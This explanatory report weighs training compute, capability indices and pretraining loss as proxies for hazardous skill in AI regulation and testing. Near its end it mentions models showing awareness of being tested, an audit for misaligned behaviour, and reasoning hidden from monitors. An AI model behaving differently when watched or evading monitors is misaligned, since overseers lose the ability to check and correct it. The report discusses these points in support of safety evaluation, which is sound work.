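Suppose developers release 100 models in a year. General capability puts 20 of them 0.5 standard deviations below the danger threshold and the other 80 1.5 below. With a correlation of 0.87, about 3.1 of the 20 and 0.1 of the 80 will actually be above it. If the test catches 90% of dangerous models, three ways of choosing which models to test give very different results:

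| Design | Tests | Dangerous models caught, out of 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every model | 100 | 2.9 |
| Only models near the threshold | 20 | 2.8 |
| A random sample | 20 | 0.6 |

Testing only the models near the threshold catches almost as many dangerous models as testing every model, at a fifth of the cost. But this design relies on the predictions it should be checking. Suppose that 10 of the 80 weaker models had specialised training that raised their hazardous skill by one standard deviation. Each would have about a 15% chance of being dangerous, so one or two would probably be dangerous and go untested.

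Testing a random sample of models is a good way to check the predictions, though a poor way to catch dangerous models. If testers picked 20 of the 80 weaker models at random, they would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the specialised ones, whose score would be about two typical errors above its prediction. If all 20 scored close to their predictions, as many as nine of the 80 could still be specialised, at the 95% confidence level.

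Developers can also combine the designs by testing in stages. The Frontier Model Forum describes a common sequence that starts with automated benchmarks, which take days. If a new model scores consistently lower than one already judged safe, the developer can usually stop there. Otherwise the developer spends a few days to a couple of weeks testing for bottlenecks, the skills that experts think an attacker lacks. The last stage is a simulation of an attack, such as an uplift trial with novices. Because simulations are so expensive, the Forum suggests running them periodically to assess the whole field and using the results to set pass marks for the cheaper tests.

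The Forum warns that benchmarks become a less reliable guide to real capabilities as models approach a danger threshold, because a small gain in score may then be a meaningful step towards it. Many developers may therefore decide in advance to run fuller testing after a set rise in performance or a set length of time, no matter how far away the threshold seems.

Testing in stages also reduces the cost of false alarms. In the example with $200 million at stake, false alarms cost an average of $1 million for each safe model tested, five times the price of the test. Suppose developers give a second test, costing $2 million, only to models that fail the first. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, false alarms fall from 10% of safe models to 1%. Testing then becomes worthwhile at a 0.3% chance of danger instead of 0.7%, so the model with a 0.6% chance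 would be worth testing. However, a dangerous model has two chances to pass, so the share of dangerous models that testers miss rises from 10% to 19%.

The first stage in the Forum's sequence already includes the domain tests WMDP and LAB-Bench (a set of practical biology research tasks) alongside general exams such as MMLU. Automated tests like these cost little to run once they exist, so even a very small residual is a poor reason to leave them out. General capability is more useful for deciding which models should also get the slow and expensive tests. A few of the remaining models, chosen at random, should get those tests too, because otherwise no one checks the prediction that the remaining models are safe.

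## Where do companies and regulators rely on a general measure?

Companies and regulators mostly use general measures to decide which models need hazard tests, and only occasionally to replace those tests. Laws use training compute, while companies compare a new model's benchmark scores with an older model's. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another measure, how well a model predicts text, as a basis for shared limits on AI development.

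### Training compute

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The standard way to estimate this number is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

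A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model for systemic risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The threshold is therefore used to determine which developers must run hazard tests, not to predict the results. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other evidence, including benchmark results. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026 the Commission can also evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover.

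European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes the law as regulating general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Compute is only a proxy for capability, so the law's compute threshold depends on two assumptions, that more compute brings more capability and that more capability brings more hazardous skill. Ren and colleagues' correlations between compute and WMDP scores support a link between compute and hazardous skill, but only for older models. Better training methods have since raised the capability that a given amount of compute produces.

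California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's recent disclosures, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this figure includes training after pretraining. Vladimir Nesov replies there that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, because McCandlish said only "most".

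Nesov also supposes that Claude Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are three times as efficient. A model of the same capability would then need only 10^26, and another improvement of that size would put it far below the American thresholds. These numbers are guesses, but any fixed compute threshold will exempt increasingly capable models as methods improve. Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for lowering the threshold to 10^25, which would offset about two threefold gains in efficiency.

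### Comparison with a model already judged safe

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. It relaxes some requirements for a "similarly safe or safer" model, notably the use of independent outside evaluators. The developer compares the new model with a reference model that has been through the full risk assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared.

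The developer compares the models separately for each risk, such as cyber offence. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also not know of any other difference, for example in architecture or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

A low general index is not enough, because the benchmarks have to be relevant to the risk. The Code mainly lets tests that need few resources replace more intensive scrutiny, assuming that the tests track the practical skill that matters. Low scores are better evidence than high ones, as Epoch AI argued about biology benchmarks.

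If the margin of error is too small, almost no model will qualify. Even a new model exactly as capable as the reference model will score higher on at least one of five benchmarks about 97% of the time by luck, assuming the errors on the benchmarks are independent. But if the margin is too large, a real gain in hazardous skill could pass as noise.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar comparison that relies more on general capability. It favours benchmarks that correlate strongly with performance in many fields, so that developers can infer hazardous skills without testing each one exhaustively. A developer can argue that a new model is weaker than one already judged safe without safeguards, though the Forum expects this to work mainly for models behind the frontier. The developer can also argue that the new model is about as capable as one made safe by specific safeguards, provided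 the new model will have similar ones. The Forum wants domain experts to look for models with similar general scores that have improved in a narrow, risky field, because the inference fails for these models.

### Anthropic's capability index

In its risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to check for a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. This is a narrower purpose than predicting hazards. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic attributed the steeper trend in index scores to advances by human researchers. The slope reflects the work that went into a model, so it doesn't measure what that model will contribute to the next one.

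Anthropic assesses hacking and biology separately, with tests such as the Firefox exploits and the uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, so it does not need the index to predict hazardous skill in those fields. Its use of the index assumes that faster growth in general scores is a sign of faster AI research, but a single very large model could produce the same jump in scores.

Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's public one give different numbers for the same models:

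| | Public index | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 129 | 127 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 130 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 149 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 169.9 |

Most of the difference seems to come from the units. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is about 1.2 times as large on Anthropic's scale as on the public one, and so is the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Fable 5. Correcting for this lowers the converted public index for Mythos Preview from about 160.4 to 159.6, almost exactly on the general trend. Test conditions also differ. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic ran Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. A rule that applied above an index of 165 would cover Fable 5 on only one of the two scales, so a legal threshold would have to specify the benchmarks and test conditions as well as the number.

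### What perplexity measures

Developers pretrain a language model by having it predict the next token in a very large body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity.

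Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4 to the four tokens of a short passage. The values of −ln(p) are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.92, and their average, the loss, is 0.80. The perplexity is e^0.80, or about 2.2, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Better prediction also allows better compression, because a program can store likely tokens in fewer bits.

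Developers usually measure the loss on text the model did not see in training. The loss can fall because the model knows more facts, follows an argument better or recognises more patterns in code, so it is a candidate for a general measure of capability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can also calculate it on scientific or technical text for an early sign of the model's knowledge in one field.

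### Pachocki's case for shared limits

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. The paper therefore recommends that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Developers could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a set milestone.

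Loss would summarise a broad range of abilities in one number, and it would not saturate as easily as an ordinary benchmark. A fall in loss could also be a warning sign of new abilities that nobody had tested for. Developers could measure loss before reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks. In that later stage, a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the values that Pachocki associates with particular abilities. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. No hazardous-task scores are attached to these values.

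The proposal is somewhat urgent because log-perplexity has recently been falling faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761, so OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about five months at the new pace, or almost three years at the old one.

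Pachocki concedes that the held-out dataset is small and comes from OpenAI's own code. Pachocki also concedes that perplexity misses whatever a model gains by reasoning at length before answering, because such reasoning does not lower perplexity. The limits Pachocki proposes would rest on other measurements as well as perplexity.

Even with better data, loss is a less direct measure of hazardous skill than a general index is. Suppose loss correlates with general capability at 0.90, general capability correlates with hazardous-task scores at 0.87, and loss predicts those scores only through general capability. The correlation between loss and hazardous-task scores would then be 0.90 × 0.87, or 0.78. Loss would explain 61% of the variance in the scores, compared with 76% for the general index.

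### What loss misses

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that basing a limit on loss has serious drawbacks.

Its clearest weakness is that it misses gains from reinforcement learning. Both 机器之心 and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) report that Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's index. The last column of the table adds the models' Virology Capabilities Test scores from TakeOverBench.

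| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Virology score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | not listed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 35% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 44% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 28% |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but differ by 15.5 points on the index, which is about a year of progress. A loss limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. The two measures of general capability therefore rank models differently even before any hazard testing.

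Among o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, the index puts the models in the same order as the virology test, while loss ranks the model with the lowest virology score first. With only three models, the whole pattern could arise because o1 and o3 reason at length and GPT-4.5 does not. But loss does not capture that difference. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses, and GPT-5.5 scored 52% on the virology test.

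Anthropic's own models show the same thing. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279, but their index rises from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. A high loss is therefore not a reason to skip safety tests, though a low loss can be a reason to run them.

The relationship between the index and loss is also unstable. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose 22 points while loss fell by 0.002. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the index rose another 27 points while loss fell by 0.141. A table for converting loss into general capability that was fitted to one of these periods would have been badly wrong in the other.

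In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. Ivanov predicted the public index of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their log-perplexity and release date. Together, these explained 90% of the variance. Among models with the same perplexity, the index still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models. Even a perfectly enforced limit would therefore only about halve the rate of progress.

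At that slower rate, models would take about four months instead of two to gain the 2.5 points that separate Claude Mythos 5 from an estimated 50% score on CyScenarioBench. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models or would hold with a limit in force. Developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else, so the slowdown could be smaller.

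### Comparing and gaming the measure

Kaplan's loss figures for Claude Fable 5.2 (0.237) and GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) aren't comparable, because each company uses its own text and units. The two models are only three points apart on Anthropic's index.

Even on the same text, a model's average loss per token depends on how its tokenizer splits the text. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, the average losses are 0.90 and 1.00. thezvi raises the concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

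These problems look solvable. Ivanov corrected for tokenizers and measured every model on the same text, all of it newer than the models' training data. He got similar results with web text, code and a miscellaneous collection. That helps answer the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that OpenAI's use of code could distort its curve, since recent models train more heavily on code. To compare closed models this way, companies would have to run a shared test on their pretrained models or let an outsider do so.

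Gaming is harder to prevent. A developer under a limit benefits if the measured loss makes its model look weaker than it is. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. In Kaplan's more realistic examples, a developer changes how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adds a second training objective, or lets the format of the test text diverge from that of the training text. Each could raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model.

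A developer can raise its model's pretraining loss at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for a low loss. To make the model look weak on a capability index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or misreport the scores, which auditors are more likely to catch. But it could still lower the model's index score by neglecting skills that count toward the index and matter little to its customers.

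Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push developers towards smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Anthropic ran an automated audit for misaligned behaviour on four models that had the same training after pretraining. The smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested. More pretraining also carries a risk. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which gives monitors less to read.

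Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. This plan, like Pachocki's, is mainly meant to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human control. Neither Kaplan nor Pachocki proposes dropping tests of biology or hacking.

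### Where domain results are still necessary

Company safety frameworks still depend on domain-specific results because they define their thresholds by what a model could help someone do. The Frontier Model Forum lists frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy a biological or chemical weapon. A score on a general index can't be matched to that threshold unless someone has tested for that ability.

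The EU's Code has a similar structure, with four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. If a model is too strong to count as "similarly safe or safer", developers must evaluate it thoroughly for each risk. They must still run the lightweight benchmarks on weaker models. California's law lets developers choose their tests, but large developers must publish how they assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, including through expert-level help with weapons.

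Developers also need domain tests to choose safeguards. A filter for questions about biological viruses does nothing against hacking, so a developer needs to know in which domain a model has crossed the threshold for dangerous capability.
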